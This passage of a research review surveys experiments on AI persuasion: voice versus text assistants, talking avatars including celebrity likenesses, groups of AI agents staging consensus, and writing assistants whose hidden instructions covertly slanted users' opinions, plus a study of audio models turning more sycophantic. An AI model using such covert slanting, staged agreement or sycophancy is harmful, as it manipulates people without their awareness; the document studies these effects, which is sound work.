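| Mental effort | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Awareness of a persuasive or selling motive | 4.55 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Attitude to the brands | 5.00 | 4.84 | 5.05 |
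| Intention to buy | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.30 |
| Brands recognised afterwards, out of 5 | 2.36 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

The text assistant seemed more human than either speaking version. People liked the brands slightly more after using the text assistant than after using the voice-only one, but the 0.16 gap is small enough to be due to chance, and their intention to buy was practically the same.

Text's advantage appears only when the researchers separate the part of the effect linked to human-likeness from the rest. After adjustment for prior differences, text scored 0.63 points higher than voice on human-likeness, and each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.48 more points of liking for the brands. Multiplying the two gives a 0.30-point advantage for text, while the rest of the effect favoured voice by 0.16 points. For intention to buy, the two parts were 0.32 and 0.25 points in opposite directions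 and nearly cancelled out. The link between human-likeness and liking is only a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, and people who enjoyed the exchange may have rated everything more highly.

The evidence that voice made people suspicious is weaker. Ischen and colleagues had thought that the effort of talking might distract people from the sales motive, but people who reported more effort were slightly more likely to notice it. The effect of voice on awareness through effort was only about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, and average awareness was lower with voice alone than with text. The researchers found no significant direct effect of the channel on awareness.

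The clearest drawback of voice was that people remembered fewer brands. Those who only heard the recipe recognised 1.6 of the five brands afterwards, compared with 2.4 for those who read it and 2.7 for those who heard it with text on screen. This fits the idea that people lose track of what they can't reread.

Uneven dropout weakens all these comparisons. The researchers excluded more than 700 people who failed attention checks, got no sound, barely used the assistant or couldn't recall what it had recommended. The voice groups seem to have lost more people, which is probably why they ended up much smaller. The remaining text users were also more familiar with virtual assistants. The researchers adjusted for that difference, but random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

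A later experiment, with some of the same researchers, found the opposite. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice or a voice whose intonation fitted what the user already knew. People who heard the fitted voice liked the brand more than people who read text. The voice seemed more human and its advice more personal, and these two impressions statistically accounted for the difference.

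### How the quality of the voice could explain the difference

In ordinary speech, people stress what is new to the listener and pass quickly over what the listener already knows. If a shopper has just asked for a light camera, a shop assistant might reply, "This one's light, and it's *waterproof*". A synthetic voice that stresses both words equally sounds like someone reading from a card. Voorveld and colleagues made a synthetic voice follow the intonation of ordinary speech. They argue that listeners hear synthetic speech as more human than text only when it reaches a certain quality, and that fitted intonation can raise it to that level.

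Voice quality could explain why the two experiments had different results on whether text or speech seemed more human. Ischen and colleagues suggest that people who read text have few clues about their partner and fill the gaps from imagination, while a synthetic voice is a clue that they're talking to a machine. If so, a poor voice would make a system seem less human than plain text, and a good voice would make it seem more human. In both experiments, people who found the agent more human also liked its recommendations more.

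An older result fits less easily. *The Effects of Modality, Device, and Task Differences on Perceived Human Likeness* (Cho, Molina and Wang, 2019) compared voice with text for virtual assistants on phones and laptops. Voice seemed more human and led to better attitudes towards the assistant, though Ischen and colleagues note that this benefit appeared for practical tasks and not for recreational ones. Voice quality alone could explain the result only if the 2019 assistants sounded better than Chrome's Xander did a year later. That is possible, but the kind of task could matter too. Attitudes towards the assistant, which the study measured, might also improve without its recommendations becoming more persuasive.

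The device may also affect how people respond to an assistant. Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people online scenarios in which an assistant made a recommendation through a smart speaker, by voice on a smartphone or as text on the phone's screen. People found the text the most persuasive, and the smart speaker raised the most concern about security. A better voice wouldn't necessarily reassure people who are worried about having a microphone at home.

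It's also unclear how much people want a machine to seem human. In Kuhail, Alimamy and Negreiros (2026), *Voice or Text?*, 40 people planned a holiday or navigated in a car with either a text or a voice assistant and then answered open-ended questions. Whether an assistant seemed authentic depended more on its competence than on emotional realism. In online experiments by Iglesias and Packard (2023), *Text vs. Voice*, people preferred to disclose information to humans by voice but to AI by text, which they saw as the authentic way for a machine to communicate. If that preference holds outside the experiments, people may tell a voice assistant less than they tell a chatbot, which would leave it less information for tailoring its arguments. The experiments measured willingness to disclose information, though, so the effect on persuasion is a guess.

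### Comparisons with current models

If poor voices were the obstacle, modern speech synthesis should have removed it. Few experiments have tested this, and none of them is large.

Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, randomly assigned 92 American adults under 41 to four groups. Three groups talked for at least seven minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older, which Claude 4 built from their answers about their lives and hopes. One group used text, one heard a synthetic copy of their own voice, and one heard that voice with an animated face. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice without a personal history. All three personalised versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the neutral voice did. The three formats did not differ significantly in this effect or in ratings of trust or persuasiveness.

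With 23 people per group, an experiment like this has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Even the most effective material in the HPV vaccine trial had a smaller effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but moderate advantage for voice. People also rated how persuasive the future self seemed, which isn't the same as changing their minds on a question.

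The channel also changed what the conversations were about. Careers made up 52.6% of the material in the typed conversations, while the spoken ones were more about the meaning of life.

The other recent test, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), is smaller still, with 24 people in its audio version. They rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, and then GPT-5 argued against their side for four turns. They could speak their replies and hear the model's through an OpenAI speech synthesiser, in clips of up to 30 seconds. Their beliefs moved significantly further in the model's direction than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated (p = 0.002).

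This shows that GPT-5 can persuade people in a conversation with sound, but gives little evidence about whether sound helps. Moore and colleagues compared the audio group with the unrelated-chat group, not with the group that debated in text. Participants also saw a transcript, so they could read the argument as well as hear it. The reported totals leave only nine people in the unrelated-chat group. A direct comparison with the 32 people who debated the same kind of statement in text would also have been very imprecise. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would extend more than 10 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a 10-point advantage for speech from no advantage.

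In *The AI's Poker Face*, the largest shifts in spoken conversations were within the range found for typed chats, but the scale, topics and participants all differed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a four-week trial that assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive voice, but the trial concerns daily use rather than a single attempt to persuade. Nobody appears to have published a large randomised experiment in which the same current model argues the same case by voice and by text, with opinions measured before and after one conversation. There is therefore no good evidence yet that today's AI systems are more or less persuasive by voice than by text.

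### Time to object

There is even less direct evidence for the theory that speech leaves people less time to object. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people to resist undue influence from AI, argues for it using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). According to the paper, people who type can revise their wording and review the answer at their own pace, while people who speak monitor themselves less and respond more spontaneously. It adds that a voice increases users' trust and their sense that somebody is there. The paper concludes that voice should make users enthusiastic about an AI system, and vulnerable to it, sooner than text does. It cites earlier psychological research for the separate steps but doesn't test the conclusion.

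Typed chat can also rush people, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest their AI's long, rapid messages may have done. Most people read faster than a voice speaking at 150 words a minute, and a caller can interrupt the voice. But speech takes away the chance to look back. People who only heard the pasta recipe remembered the brands poorly, which suggests that this loss affects listeners, but forgetting a brand name isn't the same as failing to think of an objection.

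Some evidence suggests that speaking makes people more talkative. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* reports that the business students' spoken debates with an AI opponent were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones but covered a wider range of ideas. This suggests that speaking doesn't stop people from thinking. However, the students chose their own channel, and their course expected them to argue back, unlike a customer who answers a sales call. To test the theory that speaking stops people from thinking, researchers could count the objections people raise when they speak and when they type to the same persuasive model.

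Speech can also change what the system says. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested audio language models, which take sound as input, for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user even when the user is wrong. The researchers varied whether the question and the user's follow-up were text or audio. The models gave in to misleading follow-ups most when both the question and the follow-up were spoken. Converting the instructions before the question into synthetic speech also significantly increased sycophancy. The researchers suspect that the models hold on to spoken evidence less reliably and treat a spoken remark as a stronger signal to agree. Results were mixed when the user's follow-up was correct.

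These were question-answering tests without human listeners, so they don't measure persuasion. But the results suggest that moving a model from text to speech could make it worse at talking someone out of a mistake and better at confirming one. If an experiment finds a difference between typed and spoken conversations, the difference may therefore come from changes in the model as well as in the person.

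### Which voice

Listeners may also react to the apparent sex, age or mood of a phone system's voice. AI makes it possible to study these reactions separately from the effect of what the speaker says, which human callers don't allow. For example, men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different, so a gap between male and female canvassers could come from either.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, a project at Brigham Young University, isolated the effect of voice by giving AI callers the same prompt and randomly assigning them a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The callers held live phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male voices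 were not. Gender role congruity theory predicts this result, since it holds that people judge others less favourably when their behaviour doesn't match what is expected of their sex. As a hypothetical example, a woman's voice might be less persuasive when arguing for a larger army.

The two findings seem to conflict, because a penalty on some positions should lower the average. Female voices may have done slightly better than male ones on the other positions, or the average may have fallen by too little to detect. If female voices lost 2 points on half of the topics and nothing on the rest, the overall gap would be 1 point. With about 2,150 people hearing each voice and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate, so a gap of that size could be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

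Using the same prompt for both voices doesn't guarantee the same words, because the AI responds to what it hears, and people may speak differently to a woman than to a man. The penalty could therefore come partly from differences in the conversation as well as from the sound of the voice. The experiment also can't show whether a phone call persuades better than a chat window, since it only compares two voices.

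The largest study of AI voices, *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 sales calls that a chatbot made to customers. Jia and colleagues found no voice that worked best everywhere. They argue that firms have to choose a range of voices to suit different customers, as shops do with products.

On average, statements worked better than questions or rhetorical questions, and gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the level of the city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend.

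Jia and colleagues studied actual customers on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. Like the Brigham Young researchers, they found no general advantage for either sex, but differences in particular circumstances. The long list of circumstances calls for some caution, because splitting several features of a voice by customer, price, city and day produces many comparisons, and some will differ by chance even in a very large sample. The advantage of statements over questions concerns wording, so it might apply equally to text messages.

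A firm could therefore let software try out voices and keep whichever one sells most to each kind of customer. On Klenk's account, this could be manipulative for the same reason as a web page chosen by sales tests, even if nobody meant to exploit, for example, a lonely customer's response to a gentle tone.

### AI callers and human callers

AI systems now beat champion human debaters in typed debates. In spoken tests, humans have so far outperformed AI, although the most informative tests used older systems or a very different task.

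OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice before releasing it in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, describes experiments in which people either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation of several turns, with the AI or a human as the speaker. The researchers measured shifts in hypothetical party preferences. The AI's voice was no more persuasive than a person's in either format, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips.

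OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium risk. These ratings don't show that the model was less persuasive when it spoke, because neither test compared speech with text and the two differed in almost every respect. The text test compared AI articles and chatbots on selected political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI beat the human texts in three of twelve cases, though not overall, which was enough to cross the threshold for medium risk. The voice test used a different method and measured a different outcome. Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of how a leading company first assessed the persuasiveness of an AI voice.

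Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to repay overdue consumer loans. They used a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and below a cut-off that determines how they are treated. By both methods, AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting people to repay. Switching from AI to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had heard only from humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

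Persuading someone to repay a loan is different from persuading them about a policy. Most borrowers already know they owe the money, so new facts may have little effect, while embarrassment and the sense of having made a promise to someone may have a large one. A machine might be bad at producing either feeling. That would be a weakness of AI in this kind of task, and we could infer little from it about how speech affects persuasion.

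The slower pace of speech may also explain part of the contrast with typed debates, where AI lost its lead once Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length. In a ten-minute call, an AI that talks for half the time at 150 words a minute says about 750 words. That is roughly twice what the slowed AI wrote in a debate, but well under half of what the fast one wrote. If throughput explains most of AI's advantage, a current model on the phone should still be more persuasive than most people, but by less than in a chat window. This estimate extrapolates from typed conversations, and the quality of the voice could raise or lower the AI's advantage.

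## On-screen characters and groups of AI speakers

Some AI systems appear on screen as a character, such as an animal, an invented person or a copy of a famous person. Researchers call these embodied conversational agents, or avatars. A face, like a voice, could raise trust, as Reeves and Nass's theory predicts, or put people off if it is unconvincing. It also gives designers more ways to make mistakes. Other interfaces put several AI speakers into one conversation, which could add group pressure.

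### A whale, two celebrities and an unnamed woman

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 American adults to six groups of 94 to 100. Four groups spent at least five minutes talking aloud about sustainable shopping with a character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to a chatbot with no face or voice, and the sixth had no conversation. All five AI systems used the same facts about packaging.

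Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories (fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap). One product in each pair had less packaging, and participants were scored from 0 to 4 on how often they chose it. They also answered six questions about their environmental attitudes, scored from 1 to 7. About two months later, 287 of them repeated both tasks.

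The table shows how much each group differed from the group that had no conversation, after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks differences that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Condition | Product choice, straight after | Attitudes, straight after | Product choice, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49* | +0.36* | +0.66* |
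| Greta Thunberg likeness | +0.61* | +0.22 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson likeness | +0.48* | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40* | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

All four characters increased sustainable choices immediately, while the chatbot had no effect. The differences between the characters could easily be due to chance. Comparing the unnamed woman with the chatbot is most informative about the interface, since both had an ordinary persona and similar instructions. The woman's group made 0.40 more sustainable choices out of four than the chatbot's group, or about 10 percentage points more.

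The effects were narrow, as no group differed from the no-conversation group in how much of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause, their willingness to share climate information or their support for climate policies. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them just after a conversation about packaging. Some may have picked the refill because they had guessed what the researchers wanted, which may be easier to guess, or harder to ignore, after talking to a character. The no-conversation group also improved by 0.57 choices, just from answering the questions and doing the task again.

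### What the face contributed

The experiment can't show that the face made the difference, because the characters also had a synthetic voice and held spoken conversations, while the chatbot used only text. The whole advantage could have come from the voice, or from participants paying more attention when they had to speak, since people typing to a chatbot for five minutes have plenty of time to look at something else.

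Trust probably doesn't explain the effects on choices. Participants rated the attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise of the character or chatbot they had talked to, and the unnamed woman and the chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7. The Greta Thunberg likeness had the largest effect on choices but was rated only 4.74. Credibility was statistically linked to the results only for the whale, which had the highest rating (5.32), and it accounted for about a quarter of the whale's advantage over the chatbot in product choice. If human-like cues persuade people by making a system seem more credible, as the theory suggests, these ratings should have differed more.

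The whale was the only character to change environmental attitudes significantly compared with no conversation. This may be due more to what it said than to how it looked. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn instructed it to speak as an affected animal and to connect shopping with its home and its pod. A program that labelled the characters' persuasive techniques found personal testimony in 55% of the whale's passages and in 2% to 23% of the other characters'. Afterwards, 22 of the 97 people in the whale's group mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their comments, as did one person in all the other groups combined. Testing a text-only chatbot that tells the same story would show whether the picture and voice matter.

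The evidence that the whale's influence lasted is weaker than the table suggests. Among participants who returned, the whale's group averaged 2.86 sustainable choices right after the first conversation and 3.24 two months later. If the effect had only persisted, the average would have stayed level or fallen, as it did for the other three characters. Participants could repeat their conversation at a session in between, but a software fault left many records of that session incomplete. The later result may reflect two conversations with the whale, or chance. The whale's lead over the average of the other characters was 0.33 choices, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.66.

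The future-self experiment by Albrecht and colleagues, who included both researchers from the whale experiment, found that an animated face had no reliable advantage over text or voice in trust, persuasiveness or engagement. The animated version produced the largest gain in how vividly people imagined their future selves, but its lead over text was small and not statistically significant. Participants also complained of lag and of lips that were out of sync with the speech.

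The two results are compatible. The unnamed woman's advantage over the chatbot was about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the width of its confidence interval. An experiment with 23 people per group would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. The future-self experiment also tested the effect of a moving face, not of having a face at all, because people in the text and voice groups saw a still portrait of their older selves.

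To isolate the effect of a character's face, researchers need to change only what the user sees. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without altering its voice or how it generates replies. A randomised trial with such a tool would be more useful than another comparison between a talking character and a text box.

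### Video compared with text

Research on political video offers a cleaner comparison, but it doesn't involve conversation. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 7,609 Americans, using messages drawn from 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, a participant either watched the video, read a transcript that also described what was on screen, or saw nothing.

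Watching increased people's belief that the events had really happened by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. Video's advantage in changing attitudes was smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations respectively. For example, a video of a senator calling for free college does more to convince people that the senator said it than to convince them that college should be free.

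That advantage is small in absolute terms, but so was the effect of the text. Reading a transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, so the videos were roughly twice as persuasive as the transcripts. Wittenberg and colleagues think they probably overestimated the gap, because a campaign would write a better text than a transcript. Outside an experiment, video could still have more influence by reaching more people. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a video may catch the attention of someone scrolling through a feed who would have skipped the text.

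AI-generated video doesn't seem to be more persuasive than long text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on foreign policy that compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated pictures and a short text. The video changed policy preferences about as much as the plain long text and slightly less than the text with pictures. All three were more persuasive than the short text, which fits the finding that typed chat systems persuaded more when they said more.

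The whale experiment shows a similar gap between attitudes and other outcomes. The unnamed woman clearly beat the chatbot on product choice, but her lead on attitudes was 0.11 points on the seven-point scale and was not statistically significant. Faces and voices may affect on-the-spot choices more than opinions, though one experiment with hypothetical shopping is weak evidence for a general rule.

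### Using a real person's likeness

Advertisers pay celebrities because people transfer their feelings about a familiar face to a product. Generative AI lets anyone copy a celebrity's face without permission and have the copy hold a conversation. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn instructed their AI version of Emma Watson to be warm and to draw on parasocial familiarity, the one-sided feeling of knowing a celebrity. They instructed their version of Greta Thunberg to challenge people through her moral example without shaming them.

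Participants were warned in advance that both characters were AI simulations and that neither woman had endorsed them. The characters still influenced choices, but since everyone received the warning, the experiment can't show how much the warning reduced the effect. Neither likeness was significantly more persuasive than the unnamed woman, so there is little evidence that fame helped.

Using a real person's likeness can be an ethical problem even if it doesn't make the avatar more persuasive. If a shop's avatar of Watson leads customers to believe that she recommends a shampoo, it misrepresents a fact that they would reasonably take into account, which is one feature of manipulation in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. A label can correct that belief, but it may not remove the warmth that people feel towards a familiar face. A company that uses the face for that warmth would count as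 manipulative on Klenk's account, because it did not choose the face to show customers good reasons. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, who thank two people from L'Oréal for their support, recommend that commercial avatars disclose their sponsors, their persuasive purpose and that they are synthetic.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos, can also damage the reputation of the people they portray. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment in which participants watched deepfakes of politicians voicing extreme or contradictory views. Participants who had liked the politicians thought less of them afterwards, even when they realised the videos were fake. Their wider political beliefs did not change. For example, American participants who watched a fake video of Nancy Pelosi did not become more supportive of the Capitol riot.

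Seeing and hearing a speaker can also help people detect a fake. In the experiments reported in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2,215 participants were better at telling real political speeches from fabricated ones when they had sound and pictures than when they had only a transcript. This advantage presumably depends on flaws in the fakes, so it may shrink as the software improves.

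### Several AI speakers in one conversation

People often adopt a group's views because they want to fit in (normative influence) or because they take the group's agreement as evidence that a view is right (informational influence). The second reason makes little sense with AI speakers, because one company can run five of them on the same model, and their agreement is then no stronger evidence than one speaker's opinion.

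In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. To test whether the number of speakers matters, they kept the content the same and divided it among the agents. People who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree and shifted their opinions further towards the agents' side than people who faced one. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position. With about 31 people per group, the comparison between three and five is imprecise.

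An AI speaker can also play someone who is being persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) put 480 Japanese crowd workers into text chats about healthy eating, in four groups of 120. One group talked only to a persuading agent. The other three also had an AI companion called Yuu, which raised doubts like a fellow listener. Yuu adopted the persuader's view in the third of five turns in two of these groups, and never did in the other. Because participants were part of the conversation, those in the first two of these groups saw Yuu change its mind while the agent was still trying to persuade them.

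Sasaki and Inaba also varied whether Yuu and the participant had a friendly five-turn chat first. They measured attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5, asking people before the conversation how often they ate regular or balanced meals and afterwards how often they would like to. The table shows each group's change compared with people who had only the persuader, calculated from the differences the researchers report.

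| Yuu's behaviour | Friendly chat first | Attitude change compared with no Yuu |
|---|---|---|
| Comes round | Yes | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Comes round | No | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Stays unconvinced | Yes | −0.36 (significant) |

The clearest result is that a sceptical companion made the persuader less effective. The persuader did much better with a companion that gave in than with one that held out, by 0.63 points after a friendly chat, but not significantly better than with no companion. This is good evidence that people respond to the views another AI expresses, and weaker evidence that adding a companion that gives in helps a persuader.

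Participants' acceptance jumped when Yuu gave in, which Sasaki and Inaba interpret as conformity. Part of that jump was recovery, since these participants had been less accepting than people without a companion during the first two turns, while Yuu was still objecting. They rated their acceptance at each turn afterwards, while rereading the conversation, and had practised beforehand on examples of an agent being persuaded or not. The exercise may have made them pay unusual attention to Yuu's change of mind.

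The effect of the friendly chat has another possible explanation. The chat covered whichever of exercise, sleep or cleaning the participant was worst at, so it may have put people in the mood for self-improvement as well as making them like Yuu.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, examined how disagreement within a group changes the group's influence. They put 127 people in Britain and the United States in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two agreed. In the third, the two supporters switched sides one after the other.

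On factual claims, united opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest, while differences were smaller on questions of value. This suggests that people treated agreement between agents as evidence. The gradual switch raised confidence later in the conversation, perhaps because each change of side felt like new evidence. The finding about opinions is strongest when change is measured in either direction, which includes people who moved further from the agents. When change was measured in a particular direction, the difference between united opposition and the gradual switch just missed significance (p = 0.052).

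Some participants resisted agents that sounded repetitive or scripted, and some dismissed the ones that agreed with them as "yes-men". They seem to have recognised the attempt to persuade them, drawing on what researchers call persuasion knowledge. This may help explain why Song and colleagues found that five agents did no better than three. Sasaki and Inaba also mention earlier research in which adding persuaders made people feel alienated and persuaded them less. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which a system stages agreement to steer people on politics or purchases. To be convincing, the agents would probably need different voices and some disagreements, which current models can easily produce.

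### How human-like people want AI to be

The AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports a British survey from March 2024. The institute and the polling company Deltapoll asked 1,583 adults about text chatbots and analysed 1,498 responses. Half the respondents saw each statement worded one way and half saw the opposite, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

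In customer service, 68% of respondents agreed that a company should make it clear when people are dealing with a machine, and 16% disagreed. They were more divided on whether chatbots should behave as realistically as possible, with 31% agreeing and 46% disagreeing. Most accepted stock phrases such as "happy to help" (52% to 26%), but 61% opposed a chatbot expressing joy or loneliness and 19% approved. Most also opposed relationships with AI, even where these might relieve loneliness (65% to 17%).

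People rated a whale character the most credible, even though its account of what has happened to its home comes close to the emotional expression that most respondents rejected. These results are compatible because respondents were thinking of ordinary chatbots, and people know that a talking whale isn't real. People may also respond to things they say they don't want, so a survey of preferences is a poor guide to what will influence them.

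The survey is also old, and few respondents had ever spoken to an AI system. The AI Security Institute cautioned that attitudes to speech might differ. People who had used chatbots were more relaxed about AI systems using phrases such as "I think", and people under 40 worried less about whether a system revealed that it was a machine. This suggests that opposition may have softened as chatbots became common, although the institute has not published a repeat survey that would show this.

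## Writing assistants that suggest the next words

When a writer pauses, an inline writing assistant shows a few suggested words or sentences in grey after the cursor, and pressing the tab key turns them into ordinary text. Gmail, Google Docs and Microsoft Word all offer something similar. These assistants have no face or voice and don't hold a conversation.

People can use a writing assistant without feeling persuaded. The suggestion continues a sentence that the writer began, so nobody seems to be arguing the other side. The writer can ignore, reword or delete it, and its apparent purpose is to save typing. Writers therefore have little reason to draw on their persuasion knowledge. The finished text also looks like the writer's own opinion, both to readers and to the writer.

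### A first test, on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that such suggestions can shift opinions on a public issue. It asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested text about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad.

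Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction, about 0.2 standard deviations in each case. Judges who rated the essays sentence by sentence found a larger shift in the writing, of about 0.5 standard deviations.

The fastest writers produced the most slanted posts, possibly because some paid participants accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts were also affected. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole.

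Few people noticed the slant. Of the participants whose opinion matched it, 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Of those whose opinion went against it, 30% said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. These groupings are rough because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only afterwards what they had believed at the start, and the assistant had slightly shifted those recollections. The researchers did not ask beforehand because they feared people would then stick to their answers.

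### Five more contested issues

In the larger test, an overlapping team ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, 2026). The table lists the issues and the arguments in sample suggestions that Folhapress published in *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026).

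| Issue | Side the assistant took | Argument in a sample suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised tests in education | For | They measure students efficiently and objectively |
| Death penalty | Against | Its deterrent effect is largely a myth |
| Votes for people convicted of serious crimes | Against | Their crimes show a lack of judgement |
| Genetically modified crops | For | They raise yields and resist pests |
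| Fracking for natural gas | For | It creates jobs and reduces dependence on other countries |

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests. Some wrote alone, others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, and a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then rated their opinion from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), in a question mixed in with others on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

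People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a five-step scale that spans four points. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, roughly the effect of a long, argumentative chat. The comparison is loose, because a five-step question is a coarse measure and the chat studies used other topics. Still, a tool that offers a sentence at a time does not appear to influence people much less than a chatbot that argues its case for ten minutes.

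In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the 2023 study by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They randomly assigned each person one of the other four issues. People who wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while those who wrote alone did not move significantly.

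Folhapress reports a significant shift even among people who began with extreme views. The finding is most informative when compared with results for equally extreme people who wrote without an assistant, because anyone who starts at the end of a scale can only move toward the middle.

Awareness of the assistant's influence was as low as in 2023. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

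### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they began writing and others straight after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the early warning to work, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

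One possible reason is that a warning about bias doesn't tell the writer which arguments are missing. Each suggestion may be true and sensible, so a writer who checks every sentence for errors may find little to reject. The warning after the task had another disadvantage, because participants had already written their essays. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion to have any effect, but the experiments did not test that.

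### How a suggestion might change an opinion

The simplest explanation is that people learned something from the suggestions. But the information alone can't account for the whole effect, because the assistant moved opinions further than the fixed list, which gave people the AI's arguments without helping them write. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two formats, like chatting and reading, differed in more than interactivity. People read the list once, before they started writing, while suggestions kept arriving and continued whatever sentence the writer had just begun.

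Another possibility is that people come to believe what they have written. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people are uncomfortable when what they say differs from what they think, and they may resolve this by changing what they think. Self-perception theory holds that, even without discomfort, people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written in favour of fracking may conclude that they support it. Either theory would explain why suggestions inside an essay had more influence than a list outside it. Dissonance fits the results less well, at least in the form Williams-Ceci describes, where people consciously bring their stated opinion into line with their essay, because most participants did not think their opinions had changed.

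Neither theory easily explains the results for people who accepted no suggestions. In the first experiment, 30.8% of those with an assistant accepted none, yet they still ended up closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Self-selection probably doesn't explain this. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused them all should, if anything, have been further from its position.

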